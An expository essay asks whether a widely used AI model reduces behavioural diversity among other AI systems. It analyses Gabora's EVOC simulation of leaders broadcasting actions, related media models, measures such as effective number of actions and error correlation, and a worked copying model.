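# Does one widely copied AI model make other AI systems act alike?

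## The question and the measures of variety

The behavioural diversity of a population is how many different things its members do and how evenly the members are spread across them. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how customs, tools and ideas change as people invent and copy them, often investigate it with computer simulations. One of these is EVOC ("EVOlution of Culture"), by Liane Gabora, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia. In what Gabora calls broadcasting, the action of one member, the leader, is visible to everyone and not only to its neighbours. Gabora (2013) reported that the population performs fewer different actions when the leader broadcasts.

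Many AI systems now rely on a few models. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used products that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, and found that nearly all of them rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families. If a visible leader reduces variety in a simulated society, a widely used model may do the same to the systems around it. The question here is whether the simulation result also holds for these systems. The answer depends on how the model's habits pass between systems.

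However, no single model is the sole leader. The index covers products up to the end of 2025, and usage has shifted since. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, put the largest provider at 19 per cent of usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models from many companies. Chinese models with downloadable weights accounted for about 66 per cent of activity there in July 2026. An earlier study of OpenRouter traffic, *State of AI* (2026), also concluded that no one model dominates. OpenRouter probably attracts customers who like to switch between models, so its figures may overstate the variety of the wider market. Even so, "leader" has to be defined more loosely for AI, as any model whose outputs or weights reach many other systems, and there can be several at once.

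### Two kinds of agent

EVOC is an agent-based model, a computer program in which many simple individuals, called agents, follow set rules while the researcher observes the whole group. In *How Does Culture Evolve?*, Gabora (2024) writes that the main attraction of this method is that the researcher can change one thing and hold everything else constant, which nobody can do with a real society. Gabora also calls such a model a vast simplification, whose results may or may not bear directly on human societies. This caution applies at least as strongly to AI systems, since EVOC was built to represent people.

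An action in EVOC is a posture in which each of six body parts is up, down or still, so there are 3⁶ = 729 possible actions. A fixed formula gives each action a score, called its fitness. An agent invents by altering an action it already knows, and it adopts the new version if that scores higher than its current action. It imitates by copying a neighbour's current action if that scores higher than its own. It cannot see the other actions its neighbours know.

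The word "agent" has a different meaning in AI, and explaining it requires a few other terms. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's weights as the strengths of the connections between its processing units. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, and once training stops, they determine how the model responds. Two running instances with the same weights are copies of one model. The prompt is the input the model receives, such as a question or a set of instructions.

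Copies of a model can still answer the same prompt differently. The model computes a probability for every candidate for the next fragment of text. The software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely candidate. Random sampling produces variety without invention in EVOC's sense, since every copy draws from the same probabilities.

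An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools such as a web browser, a file system or a memory. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), such an agent can also plan, adapt over many steps and delegate tasks, with little or no human oversight. Its actions are mostly calls to tools, for example to run a search, open a file or cancel a booking.

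### Three routes from one model to many systems

A leading model's habits can spread to other systems in three ways. Many systems can run the same weights, as when one company's customer-service chatbot uses another company's model. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Finally, an AI agent can read another model's outputs while it works, in a message, a shared file or a summary of what other agents have done.

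Only an AI agent that reads messages while it works resembles a learner who watches someone, because it may already have an answer of its own and can keep it or change it. Systems with the same weights would act alike even if they never had contact with each other. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs during training, and the developers choose the teacher and the examples. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples. Training pushes the student towards the teacher's outputs, including its useless habits as well as its useful ones, whereas an agent in EVOC compares its own action with another's and keeps the better one.

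The match is loose even there. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams of AI agents that score a piece of code, a job applicant or a scientific paper, receive a common update on the round, and score again. They call the update step "broadcast", as Gabora does, but the update is not one leader's action. In the hiring task, it was all the evaluators' comments joined together. The agents also have no fixed formula for deciding which score is better. In the basic set-up, every agent was a copy of one model with a different role, so the agents shared weights before they read anything from each other. Anyone who finds such a team in agreement therefore has to work out how much of the agreement came from what the agents read.

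### Wording, actions and errors

AI systems can act alike in what they write, what they do, or the mistakes they make. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the wording and actions of models from eight providers with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Another language model rated the similarity of the replies' wording from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the similarity of actions as a percentage, based on which tools each model used, in what order, and how it reused the results.

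Two systems may take the same action only because the task requires it. Every system that cancels a flight must call the cancellation tool, so this shared step is not evidence of a shared habit. Yang and colleagues therefore looked for optional actions, which some successful systems take and others skip, such as looking up the reservation once more before cancelling it. If two models make the same optional choices task after task, a shared source becomes more likely, though it is not the only explanation.

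Across the models, the scores for wording and actions had a correlation of 0.491, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in step and 0 that they have no linear relation. The two are therefore linked, but loosely enough to leave much room for exceptions. For example, DeepSeek V3.1, run without its reasoning mode, wrote more like Claude than Gemini 3 Pro did (3.40 against 2.60) but acted less like it (75.1 per cent against 78.5 per cent). This is not very surprising, since a developer can change a model's tone with a modest amount of training without changing how it uses tools.

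Two agents can make the same error or different errors whether or not their actions or wording match. They may call the same tools in the same order and then misread different lines of the result, or they may reach the same wrong figure and report it in quite different words. The main measure for multiple-choice tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. Agreement on right answers would have been little help, because two accurate models agree simply by being accurate. For the same reason, a lack of variety is not in itself a fault, since ten agents that all give the correct answer show no variety in their answers but make no errors.

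### Measures, with small examples

Suppose ten AI agents handle the same customer complaint. Six refund the money, two ask for a receipt, one offers a voucher and one passes the case to a human. The simplest measure of variety is the number of distinct actions, which is 4. This count does not reflect how common each action is, and a single unusual agent raises it by one. The share of agents that take the most common action, here 60 per cent, has the opposite weakness, since it does not reflect how the remaining agents behave.

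The effective number of actions takes every action's share into account. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, or 1/Σp², where p is the share of an action. For the ten agents the sum is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, so the effective number is about 2.4. This means the group is as varied as one that divides equally among 2.4 actions. If the agents had split three, three, two and two, the count would still be 4, but the effective number would be about 3.8. The effective number equals the plain count only when all the actions are equally common.

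Economists measure market concentration with the same sum, using shares in per cent. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) explains that this Herfindahl–Hirschman index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four firms of equal size. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of firms. *Artificial Intelligence* reports an index near 1,150 for providers on OpenRouter, which corresponds to about 8.7 providers of equal size.

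Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of agents that do the same thing. Ten agents form 45 pairs. The six that refund make 15 matching pairs and the two that ask for a receipt make one, so agreement is 16 out of 45, or 36 per cent. The sum Σp² is the chance that two randomly drawn agents match when the same agent can be drawn twice. In a large population, the difference between the two measures disappears. For two models compared on a long list of questions, agreement is the share of questions on which their results match.

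That figure has to be compared with a baseline. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of the questions. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, they will match in this way on 68 per cent of the questions by chance. This formula is the simplest baseline in use, and Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that apparent similarity can almost disappear under a different baseline.

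Error correlation, written ρ, measures how much more often two agents are wrong together than they would be by chance. For two agents that are each wrong with probability p, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) defines it as the probability that both are wrong, minus p², divided by p(1 − p). If each agent is wrong on 20 per cent of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4 per cent, and ρ is 0. If both are wrong on 12 per cent, ρ is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5. If they always fail together, ρ is 1. For copies of one model, ρ tends to be well above 0. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested language models on the card game Hanabi and found that three copies observing the same teammate were all wrong far more often than independent errors would predict.

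With ρ one can ask how many independent agents a group is worth. Let N agents each estimate something, with errors that average zero and have the same variance σ² (the average squared error), and let every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of the group's average is then σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N. For M independent agents it would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten agents with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation M cannot exceed two, however many agents are added. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for AI agents that share a base model: neither adding agents nor varying their prompts further can remove an error that all the agents have in common.

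*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, which bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The error correlation, ρ, was about 0.70, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. When the researchers raised the temperature, which makes sampling more random, from 0.3 to 1.0, ρ fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy hardly changed, but the ten copies were still equivalent to only 1.7 forecasters. At a temperature of 1.5 they were equivalent to 3.4, but accuracy fell from about 69 to 62 per cent, on questions where guessing would score 50. Because the formula describes an average of estimates rather than a betting market, the researchers treated it as an approximation and checked it against the market's actual accuracy.

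The value of ρ also depends on what counts as an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 models on Fermi estimation, which involves rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. When the study measured each answer from the average of its own model's answers to that question, repeated answers were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and +0.032. When it measured the models' average answers from the truth, different models erred on the same questions in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.827, or between 0.60 and 0.69 by methods less sensitive to extreme values. A model's repeated answers scatter independently around an average that is itself wrong, so averaging more of them removes the scatter but not the shared error. Here, ρ therefore always refers to errors measured from the right answer.

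## The simulation in which everyone sees the leader

No action in EVOC is right or wrong, and several actions can share the highest score. A population in which everyone does equally well may therefore perform one action or dozens. Because variety can fall without changing how well the agents do, a researcher can study a leader's effect on variety separately from its effect on scores.

EVOC builds on an older program called Meme and Variations, or MAV. *Meme and Variations* (Gabora, 1995) presented MAV as the first computational model of the evolution of culture, rather than of culture's effect on biological evolution. MAV's agents don't die or have offspring, and only their actions change. EVOC keeps MAV's rules for inventing and imitating and adds leaders, borders, sparse populations and a second task.

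### How a run works

The standard world is a ten-by-ten grid with one agent in each cell. The grid wraps round, so an agent on the right edge is next to one on the left edge. In MAV every agent has eight neighbours. The EVOC runs in *The Relationship between Creativity, Imitation, and Cultural Diversity* (Gabora and Leijnen, 2013) used only the four that share a side with the agent's cell.

All the agents stand still at the start. In each iteration, or round, every agent either invents or imitates, with equal probability in the standard set-up. An agent that invents starts from its current posture and changes each of the six body parts with probability 1/6. One part changes on average, though about a third of attempts change nothing. The agent works out the score of the new posture before trying it.

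*Modeling Cultural Dynamics* (Gabora, 2008) and Gabora's other 2008 paper on EVOC both give the probability of change as 0.17 per cent. This must be a misprint for 17 per cent, because both papers justify the figure by noting that an average of one body part then changes per invention. At 0.17 per cent, a part would change only about once in a hundred inventions. *An Agent-based Simulation of the Effectiveness of Creative Leadership* (Leijnen and Gabora, 2010) gives the correct value, 1/6.

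Agents use what they have learned when they invent new actions. Each agent has a small neural network with nodes for the six body parts and for general ideas such as "arm", "left", "movement" and "symmetry". If an agent adopts an action that involves more movement than its previous one, it becomes more likely to add movement when it next invents. It learns about symmetry in the same way. If the researcher switches this learning off, the agents invent at random.

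An agent that imitates picks a neighbour at random and calculates the score of that neighbour's action. If the score is no higher than its own, it tries another neighbour, until it finds a better action or runs out of neighbours. When it finds a better action, it copies the whole action. With broadcasting switched on, an agent can also copy the leader, wherever the leader is on the grid. The leader can copy only its immediate neighbours.

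In a typical run, the average score climbs from the start. The number of different actions rises as agents try things out, then falls as the good ones spread. So a population without a leader also loses variety, and how much it loses depends heavily on how often the agents invent. In Gabora's runs of MAV, agents that invented on a quarter of their turns ended up with one or two different actions among them, compared with seven or eight for agents that invented on three-quarters of their turns and ten or eleven for agents that never imitated. Gabora and Leijnen later found the same tendency in EVOC. Averaged over 100 runs, populations had more actions, both at their peak and at the end, when they had more inventors and when those inventors invented more often.

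### One imitation step and the ties it leaves

EVOC has two scoring formulas. The simpler one scores an action as a way of making a tool:

F₂ = 2.5(L + R + 2H).

L is 1 if the left leg is in the required position and 0 if it is not. R is defined the same way for the right leg. H is 1 if the head is moving. The idea is that a toolmaker keeps both feet still and moves the head to inspect the work. The arms do not count because they may shape the tool or hold it. The hips do not count either. The highest score is 2.5 × 4 = 10.

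Suppose an agent has its left leg in the required position, its right leg out of position and its head moving. Its score is 2.5(1 + 0 + 2) = 7.5. The first neighbour it looks at has both legs in position but a still head, which gives 2.5(1 + 1 + 0) = 5, so the agent does not copy it. The second has both legs in position and its head up, which gives 10, so the agent copies its posture, including the positions of its arms and hips, which contributed nothing to the score. Those positions are therefore optional actions in the sense introduced earlier.

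Of the 729 possible actions, 54 tie for the maximum score of 10. Each leg has one acceptable position out of three, the head has two, and the hips and each arm have three, which gives 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54. An agent that performs any of these actions never changes again, because it adopts a copied or invented action only if the new one scores higher. A leader can therefore reduce variety only by influencing agents before they find a top-scoring action of their own.

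The other formula comes from MAV and scores an action as a mating display. An action scores higher if the head stays still, every other body part moves, and the two arms move in opposite directions, as do the two legs. The arms can meet these rules in two ways, the legs in two, and the remaining body part (a tail in MAV, the hips in EVOC) in two, so eight actions get the top score. They are also harder to find, because the best position for one arm depends on what the other arm is doing, and an agent may have to change both at once to improve.

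### The broadcasting run

In *Modeling Cultural Dynamics*, Gabora compared populations of 100 agents with between zero and five leaders. After 20 iterations the differences were large.

| Leaders | Different actions | Agents on the commonest action | Effective number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 41% | 2.8 to 4.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 84% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 9 | 31% | 3.5 to 6.4 |

The last column is calculated from Gabora's figures. It gives ranges because the effective number also depends on how the remaining agents divide among the other actions. The effective number is largest when they divide equally. Without a leader, that means 59 agents share seven actions, so the sum of squared shares is 0.41² + 0.59²/7 ≈ 0.218 and the effective number is 1/0.218, or about 4.6. The same calculation gives at most 1.4 with one leader and 6.4 with five. The lower ends of the ranges are for populations in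 which the remaining agents use as few actions as possible.

One leader reduces variety more than the plain count of actions suggests. Five of the eight actions are still in use, but only 16 agents perform the four less common ones. However those 16 divide, the effective number of actions stays between 1.38 and 1.40, well below the lowest value possible without a leader. The comparison between five leaders and none is less clear. The count and the share of the most common action both suggest more variety with five leaders, but the two ranges for the effective number overlap.

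These figures come from single runs, one for each number of leaders. Chance plays a large part in which actions survive, so another set of runs would give different numbers. The direction of the effect is better supported. In the other 2008 paper, Gabora averaged 100 runs with one randomly chosen leader who broadcast the whole time, and the population again performed fewer actions than it did without a leader. Gabora's later chapters repeat the figures of 41 and 84 per cent, but these come from the same run.

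In the run with the published figures, the program also picked a new leader at random in every iteration, so no agent led for long. If 40 per cent of the agents perform some action, that action has a 40 per cent chance of being the one everyone sees next. Actions that are already common are therefore seen most often and become more common still. A fixed leader would instead spread its own habits to everyone. A widely used AI model is closer to a fixed leader, since its weights don't change between releases.

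When there were several leaders, each agent copied the one whose action was most similar to its own. This rule protects variety by itself, because an agent that already raises its left arm will tend to follow a leader who does the same, and the population can split into lasting, separate groups. Five leaders might well have preserved less variety if agents had picked among them at random. Gabora attributes the recovery to the number of leaders, but this run combined several leaders with the similarity rule, and its design doesn't separate their effects.

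Some of the variety after 20 iterations may also have been temporary. Gabora does not name the scoring formula for this run. If it was the mating formula, which gives only eight actions the maximum score, at least one of the nine actions in the five-leader population scored below the maximum, and the agents performing it would eventually have switched to another action.

### Whether a leader improves the population's score

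Gabora's papers disagree on whether a leader raises the fitness of actions. The abstracts of both 2008 papers report that it does, but the body of *Modeling Cultural Dynamics* reports that broadcasting has no significant effect on fitness. *The Creative Process of Cultural Evolution* (2018) reports a modest increase. The 2024 chapter, *How Does Culture Evolve?*, may explain the difference. It reports no effect when the leader is a random agent, and a modest gain when the program makes the agent with the highest-scoring action the leader.

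The 2024 version is the most plausible. A random agent's action is, on average, only average, so many of the agents who see it are already doing something as good or better and ignore it. The best agent's action is an improvement for nearly everyone. In either case there is also little room for a lasting gain, because the standard population reaches top-scoring actions without a leader, and no leader can take it past 10.

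According to all the accounts, broadcasting speeds up the population's convergence on the best actions. If so, it should raise the average score for at least part of the run, even under a random leader. "No effect" probably means that this gain was too small or too brief to stand out.

A leader may be more useful where ideas spread poorly. Gabora ran EVOC with many empty cells, which left some agents in small, isolated clusters. Good actions could not spread between clusters, and this lowered average scores. Gabora reports that broadcasting reduced this disadvantage.

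Gabora cites an earlier paper, *Groups of Agents with a Leader* (Gigliotta, Miglino and Parisi, 2007), which found something similar in another kind of simulation. Agents search a grid of 50 by 50 cells for a target, and the group's performance is measured by how long the last agent takes to arrive. A follower that cannot detect the target moves partly at random and partly towards the leader. In groups of 50 that could not communicate, a leader cut the average time from 8,244 steps to 1,984, because the followers stayed together and were nearby when one of them found the target. When any agent that found the target could tell all the others, a leader increased the time from 45 steps to 119, and in groups of ten from 95 to 679. A group that stays together covers less ground, and being close by gives no advantage when everyone hears of a discovery immediately.

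The study measures how fast a group searches, not how many different things its members do, so it supports Gabora's result only indirectly. It suggests that a leader would do harm when good solutions already spread easily, because the leader would add little to their spread but still narrow the search for new ones.

### Inventive and uninventive leaders

Leijnen and Gabora tested whether a leader who keeps inventing adds variety, or at least removes less of it. Each run had 99 followers and one randomly chosen leader, who broadcast throughout. They varied the leader's probability of inventing in each iteration from 0 to 1 and averaged 100 runs for each setting.

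When the followers never invented, the average score rose with the leader's inventiveness. But when each follower had just a 5 per cent chance of inventing in each iteration, the leader's inventiveness made almost no difference. One would expect this, because the 99 followers together make about five attempts at invention per iteration, and the leader can add at most one.

An inventive leader increased the number of different actions, but only early in the run. Later all the agents performed the same action, however inventive the leader was, even though seven other actions would have scored just as well. Leijnen and Gabora report that followers who invented more often started with more variety but also ended with a single action. They conclude that leadership reduces diversity in the long run, whatever the leader is like.

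The experiment does not fully establish that, because it has no comparison runs without a leader. When followers never invent, every new action comes from the leader, so the set-up guarantees unanimity once the leader stops changing. Followers that invent only rarely might have become nearly unanimous anyway, as the agents in MAV did without a leader.

The result for more inventive followers is stronger evidence, but it is puzzling. Under the published rules, a follower who had found one of the other seven actions would have no reason to give it up for an equally good one. Perhaps the leader's action reached everyone first in every run. Or perhaps the ties were not exact. MAV stores each body part's position as a number between −0.5 and 0.5 and computes the mating score from such numbers, so two postures that count as equally good might have slightly different scores, and the better one would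 then replace the other.

In a second experiment, Leijnen and Gabora had the leader invent in every iteration while the followers only imitated, and varied how much the leader changed each time. Early in the run, average scores were highest when the leader changed every body part. Later, a change rate of about 40 per cent was best, since large changes break up combinations that already work. In *Are Effective Leaders Creative?*, Gabora (2015) tentatively concludes that a new company needs a more creative leader than an established one. Gabora also writes that societies with a leader find the best solutions faster but find fewer of them.

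### Borders, population density and several needs

Borders have roughly the opposite effect to a leader. Agents on different sides of a border copy each other less often, or not at all, depending on the setting, so each side settles on its actions separately. In Gabora's runs, this slowed the population's progress towards good actions and left a greater variety of actions in use.

In Gabora's more interesting case, a border erodes during the run, as the chance of copying across it rises from zero. Each side develops its own solutions before the best ones spread to the other, and according to Gabora, the population's score rises without a loss of variety. The published example is thin evidence for this because it shows one small world after only four iterations, which is too early to tell which actions survive. The agents on one side also invented at twice the rate of those on the other, so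 the border is not the only possible cause of the difference between the two sides.

Variety also depends on whether the grid wraps round. If it does not, agents at the edges and corners have fewer neighbours and more opportunity to keep an unusual action. A grid that wraps round had more variety at first than a square grid with edges, but less in the long run.

Gabora writes in the 2008 abstracts that diversity rises with population density. This is true of the peak, when a crowded world has more agents trying things out, but diversity then falls less steeply in a sparse world, because isolated clusters go on doing what they did before. Some of those actions are inferior, so part of the extra diversity in a sparse population consists of actions that its members would drop if they could see something better.

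All these changes affect who can copy whom. Adding a second need works differently, because it changes which actions are worth copying. Gabora combined the two scoring formulas into one, with a weight for each:

F₁₊₂ = 0.5(yF₁ + zF₂),

where F₁ is the mating score, F₂ is the tool-making score, and y and z set their importance. The second need consistently increased the number of different actions and tended to lower the average score on either need taken alone. A look at the formulas shows why the scores fall. A perfect mating display requires a still head and perfect toolmaking a moving one, so no posture can score 10 on both, and agents have to settle for compromises.

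### Broadcasting as a model of media

Gabora intended broadcasting to represent public performances, radio, television and the internet. In *Modeling Cultural Dynamics*, Gabora suggests that media made opinions and behaviour more alike when there was only one station, and that today's many channels may make them less alike. The evidence for the second claim is the run with five leaders, in which agents followed the leader most like themselves. This is a fairly reasonable model of media, since people do choose channels that suit them. But the result then depends partly on that choice, and five channels that everyone watched equally might have a different effect.

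In the 2024 chapter, Gabora also draws a parallel with human societies, where leaders may reduce diversity by enforcing norms and helping people to coordinate. EVOC cannot test this idea, because its agents gain nothing by doing what others do and suffer nothing for being different.

Other simulations of media have produced the opposite result. Most of them build on a model that the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in 1997. Each agent has cultural features, such as language and religion, and each feature takes one of several values, called traits. Two neighbours interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they agree. If they interact, one copies a single trait from the other. In *Information feedback and mass media effects in cultural dynamics* (2007), González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues added a broadcaster that sends every agent the most common trait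 for each feature. They used 2,500 agents with five features each.

With ten possible traits per feature, the population ended with one culture if there was no broadcaster, and with many if the broadcaster was strong, meaning that agents often attended to it instead of to a neighbour. With thirty possible traits, the population stayed divided without a broadcaster, and a very weak broadcast reduced the number of separate groups. Across this wider range of settings, only strong broadcasts created differences in the long run, which narrows the earlier conclusion of Shibanai and colleagues (2001) that mass media create such differences.

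Peres and Fontanari (2011), in *The media effect in Axelrod's model explained*, traced the effect to the rule that an agent cannot copy a broadcaster with which it shares no trait. With five features and five possible traits for each, (1 − 1/5)⁵, or about 33 per cent, of agents start with no trait in common with the broadcaster. They can copy it only after picking up one of its traits from a neighbour, and the more often agents turn to the broadcaster, the less often they turn to neighbours. Peres and Fontanari used a fixed message, unlike González-Avella and colleagues, but still found more separate groups as the broadcaster grew stronger.

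The variety that survives in their model is limited. The broadcaster's culture always formed the largest group, larger than all the others together, and in large populations the other groups had only about three members each. Even if agents attended only to the broadcaster, the remaining 67 per cent would all end up with its culture, so the effective number of cultures would be no more than about 2.2, although a count of groups would give hundreds. The broadcaster in this model therefore both dominates the population and increases the number of groups, and which of these effects a researcher reports depends partly on the measure.

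The result changes again if every agent has at least some chance of copying the broadcaster. *Induced cultural globalization by an external vector field* (Rodríguez, del Castillo-Mussot and Vázquez, 2008) made this change and added a setting for how much agents trust the broadcast. With full trust, the population could end up with only the broadcaster's culture, even where it would otherwise have stayed divided. With low trust, the population sometimes also became uniform, but in a culture that shared no trait with the broadcaster's, an effect the paper calls negative publicity.

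EVOC is closest to the case with full trust. Every agent can see the leader's action and copies it whenever doing so raises the agent's own score, however different the agent's habits are. The review *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) notes that researchers often need extensive sensitivity analyses, in which they rerun a model with other settings, to interpret agent-based models. For broadcasting, the most important setting seems to be whether an agent can avoid the leader's influence. A system that runs a leading AI model's weights cannot, but an AI agent that only reads the model's messages might.

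### A closed set of actions with a fixed score

EVOC comes to a standstill once the agents have settled on some of the best actions, as Gabora acknowledges. The postures and the formula never change, and no action can score above 10. A population in which everyone performs the same top-scoring action does as well as one that uses all eight, so the simulation's design guarantees that losing the other seven does no harm.

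Gabora and Leijnen also write that diversity has little value while conditions stay the same but becomes important when they change, because today's best solution may fail tomorrow. In a 2015 essay, Gabora similarly warns that leaders in a fast-changing world may draw people away from their own creative paths. The warning is sensible, but the leadership runs could not test it because they kept the score fixed.

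The closed set does have the advantage that the researcher can list every top-scoring action in advance and count how many the population missed. Nobody can do this for most real tasks. If ten AI agents all repair a program in the same way, an observer usually cannot tell whether they overlooked one equally good method or fifty. EVOC also shows that a leader can reduce variety even when agents copy only to raise their own scores, not to conform.

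EVOC is much less useful for studying how mistakes spread, because its agents know the exact score of another agent's action before they copy it. A leader can therefore never persuade them to adopt something worse than what they already do. People judge by appearances, as does an AI agent that reads another's confident answer, so a leader could spread an error among them as easily as a good idea.

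Later versions of EVOC relax some of these limits. In one, agents can join single postures into sequences of any length, which Gabora calls chaining. Gabora reports that, averaged over 500 runs, chaining raised both the average score and the number of different actions. The score no longer had a ceiling, and the set of best actions kept changing as agents found better ones. In another version, agents with low scores made larger changes when they invented, which helped most when the scoring formula changed partway through the run. Even so, the new actions remained predictable, and none created a use for other inventions, as the car did for seat belts and traffic lights.

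The leadership experiments of 2008 and 2010 used single postures, so they don't show how a leader affects a population whose best action keeps changing. A leader could help by spreading each improvement faster and giving everyone a better starting point for the next. But it could also narrow the search, because agents that all build on the same action tend to explore similar ones, much as Gigliotta and colleagues' followers searched only near their leader.

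As another simplification, agents copy a whole posture or nothing, so an agent cannot take the leader's head position and keep its own arm positions. Gabora and Leijnen think this rule partly caused the loss of variety, and they expect selective copying to reduce that loss. Selective copying could make a large difference in the tool-making task, where an agent that copied only the legs and head would still score 10, and all 27 combinations of arms and hips could remain. All-or-nothing copying does make the loss easier to calculate, because every agent that copies the leader gives up its old action completely.

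## A calculation of how much variety a leader removes

When a leader broadcasts in EVOC, variety falls both because the population finds better actions and because everyone can see the same leader. The model below isolates the leader's effect by making copying independent of quality. It is a small illustration, not a published result, and anyone can check it with a calculator.

### The model

There are N followers and k leaders. Each leader always performs the same action, and no two leaders share an action. In each step, a follower copies a randomly picked leader with probability b, or invents an action that nobody has performed before with probability μ. Otherwise, with probability c = 1 − b − μ, it copies what a randomly picked follower did in the previous step. If it picks itself, it keeps its action.

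Take a single leader, and let x be the share of followers performing its action. In the next step a share b copies the leader directly. A share c copies a follower, who has the leader's action with probability x. The average share in the next step is therefore b + cx, and it stops changing when x = b + cx, which gives

x = b/(1 − c) = b/(b + μ).

With b = 0.1 and μ = 0.05, two thirds of the followers end up with the leader's action, although only a tenth of them copy the leader in any one step. The rest get it by copying other followers. Tracing a follower's action back from copier to copier eventually leads to either the leader or an inventor, and the probability that it leads to the leader is b/(b + μ). The leader's final share therefore depends only on the ratio of b to μ. Their sum determines how fast the population reaches that share. Here the average share rises from zero to about 54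 per cent in ten steps.

### The chance that two followers match

Let F be the probability that two different followers perform the same action. An inventor matches nobody, so two followers can match only if both copy.

- Both copy a leader with probability b². They match if they picked the same leader, which has a chance of 1/k. This contributes b²/k.
- One copies a leader and the other copies a follower with probability 2bc, because either of them can be the one that copies the leader. On average, a share b/(k(1 − c)) of the followers already performs that leader's action. This contributes 2b²c/(k(1 − c)).
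- Both copy followers with probability c². With a chance of 1/N they pick the same follower and are certain to match. Otherwise they pick two different followers, who match with probability F. This contributes c²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)F].

Once the population has settled down, F is the same on average from one step to the next. Setting F equal to the sum of these contributions and solving for it gives

F = [b²/k + 2b²c/(k(1 − c)) + c²/N] / [1 − c²(1 − 1/N)].

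For 100 followers with μ = 0.05 and no leader, c is 0.95 and the terms with b vanish. F is then 0.009025/0.106525, or about 0.085, so the effective number of actions, 1/F, is about 12. With one leader and b = 0.1, c is 0.85. The terms in the numerator are 0.01, 0.1133 and 0.0072, and the denominator is 0.2847, so F is about 0.46 and the effective number of actions falls to about 2.2. Most of the numerator comes from the middle term, which covers the case where one follower copies the leader and the other copies a follower that already has the leader's action.

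| Chance of copying a leader (b) | Followers with a single leader's action | Effective number, one leader | Effective number, five leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| 0.01 | 17% | 10.4 | 13.2 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 80% | 1.6 | 7.2 |

F leaves out the pairing of a follower with itself, which the sum Σp² includes. Adding this pairing to F changes the values for b = 0.1 only a little, to 2.2 with one leader and 8.3 with five, and lowers the value without a leader to 10.7. These figures come from averages over many runs, and a single run could look quite different.

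Five leaders remove much less variety than one because they split the followers who copy leaders into five groups. The results fall in roughly the same order as in Gabora's broadcasting runs, though the numbers are not comparable. Followers in this model pick a leader at random, so several leaders can preserve variety even if nobody prefers the leader most like themselves. But the leaders have to stay different from each other, which is an assumption of the model.

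They also need audiences of similar size. If the audiences differ in size, the sum of the squared audience shares replaces 1/k. Suppose one of five leaders gets 60 per cent of the copying and the others get 10 per cent each. The sum is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40, so the five count as only 2.5 leaders, and the effective number of actions is 5.0 instead of 8.9.

### Larger populations

With eight equal leaders and b = 0.1, the effective number is about 12.6, slightly more than with no leader. This is because a population of 100 loses many inventions by accident, and eight permanent actions make up for that loss. Larger populations lose fewer inventions and so have more variety for a leader to remove, which means this result does not show that eight leaders are harmless in general.

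Without a leader, the effective number is 1 + N(1/c² − 1), which is close to 1 + 2Nμ when μ is small. It rises from about 12 for 100 followers to about 1,080 for 10,000. With one leader and b = 0.1, the same increase in followers raises it only from 2.18 to 2.25. In a very large population, F approaches b²/(k(b + μ)²), which does not depend on N. With five leaders, the effective number is therefore at most 11.25, and a population of 10,000 would need about 670 leaders to be as varied as it is without any.

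This is probably the most useful result for AI, where one model may reach millions of systems. Adding more systems does not restore variety if they keep copying the same few sources at the same rate, but more invention does. In a very large population with one leader, doubling μ to 0.1 raises the limit from 2.25 to 4.

### A leader that keeps changing

Now suppose that the single leader switches to a completely new action with probability r in each step. After a switch, nobody has its current action yet, so the average share of followers who match the leader falls to

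(1 − r)b/(1 − (1 − r)c).

This expression replaces b/(1 − c) in the middle term of F. If the leader switches as often as a follower invents (r = 0.05), the effective number is 2.8, barely more than with a fixed leader. If it switches in half the steps, the number is 8.9. If it switches in every step, the number is 16.5, which is higher than without a leader, because each of the leader's actions works like an invention that about ten followers adopt together.

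Variety at one moment and variety over time can therefore be very different. If we pool all the actions that 100 followers take over 1,000 steps, the effective number of actions is still only about 2 with a fixed leader, roughly 60 with a leader that switches every 20 steps on average, and roughly 280 without a leader. Frequent switching restores some of the variety over time, but most followers still move together from one action to the next, so any single step usually has one or two common actions.

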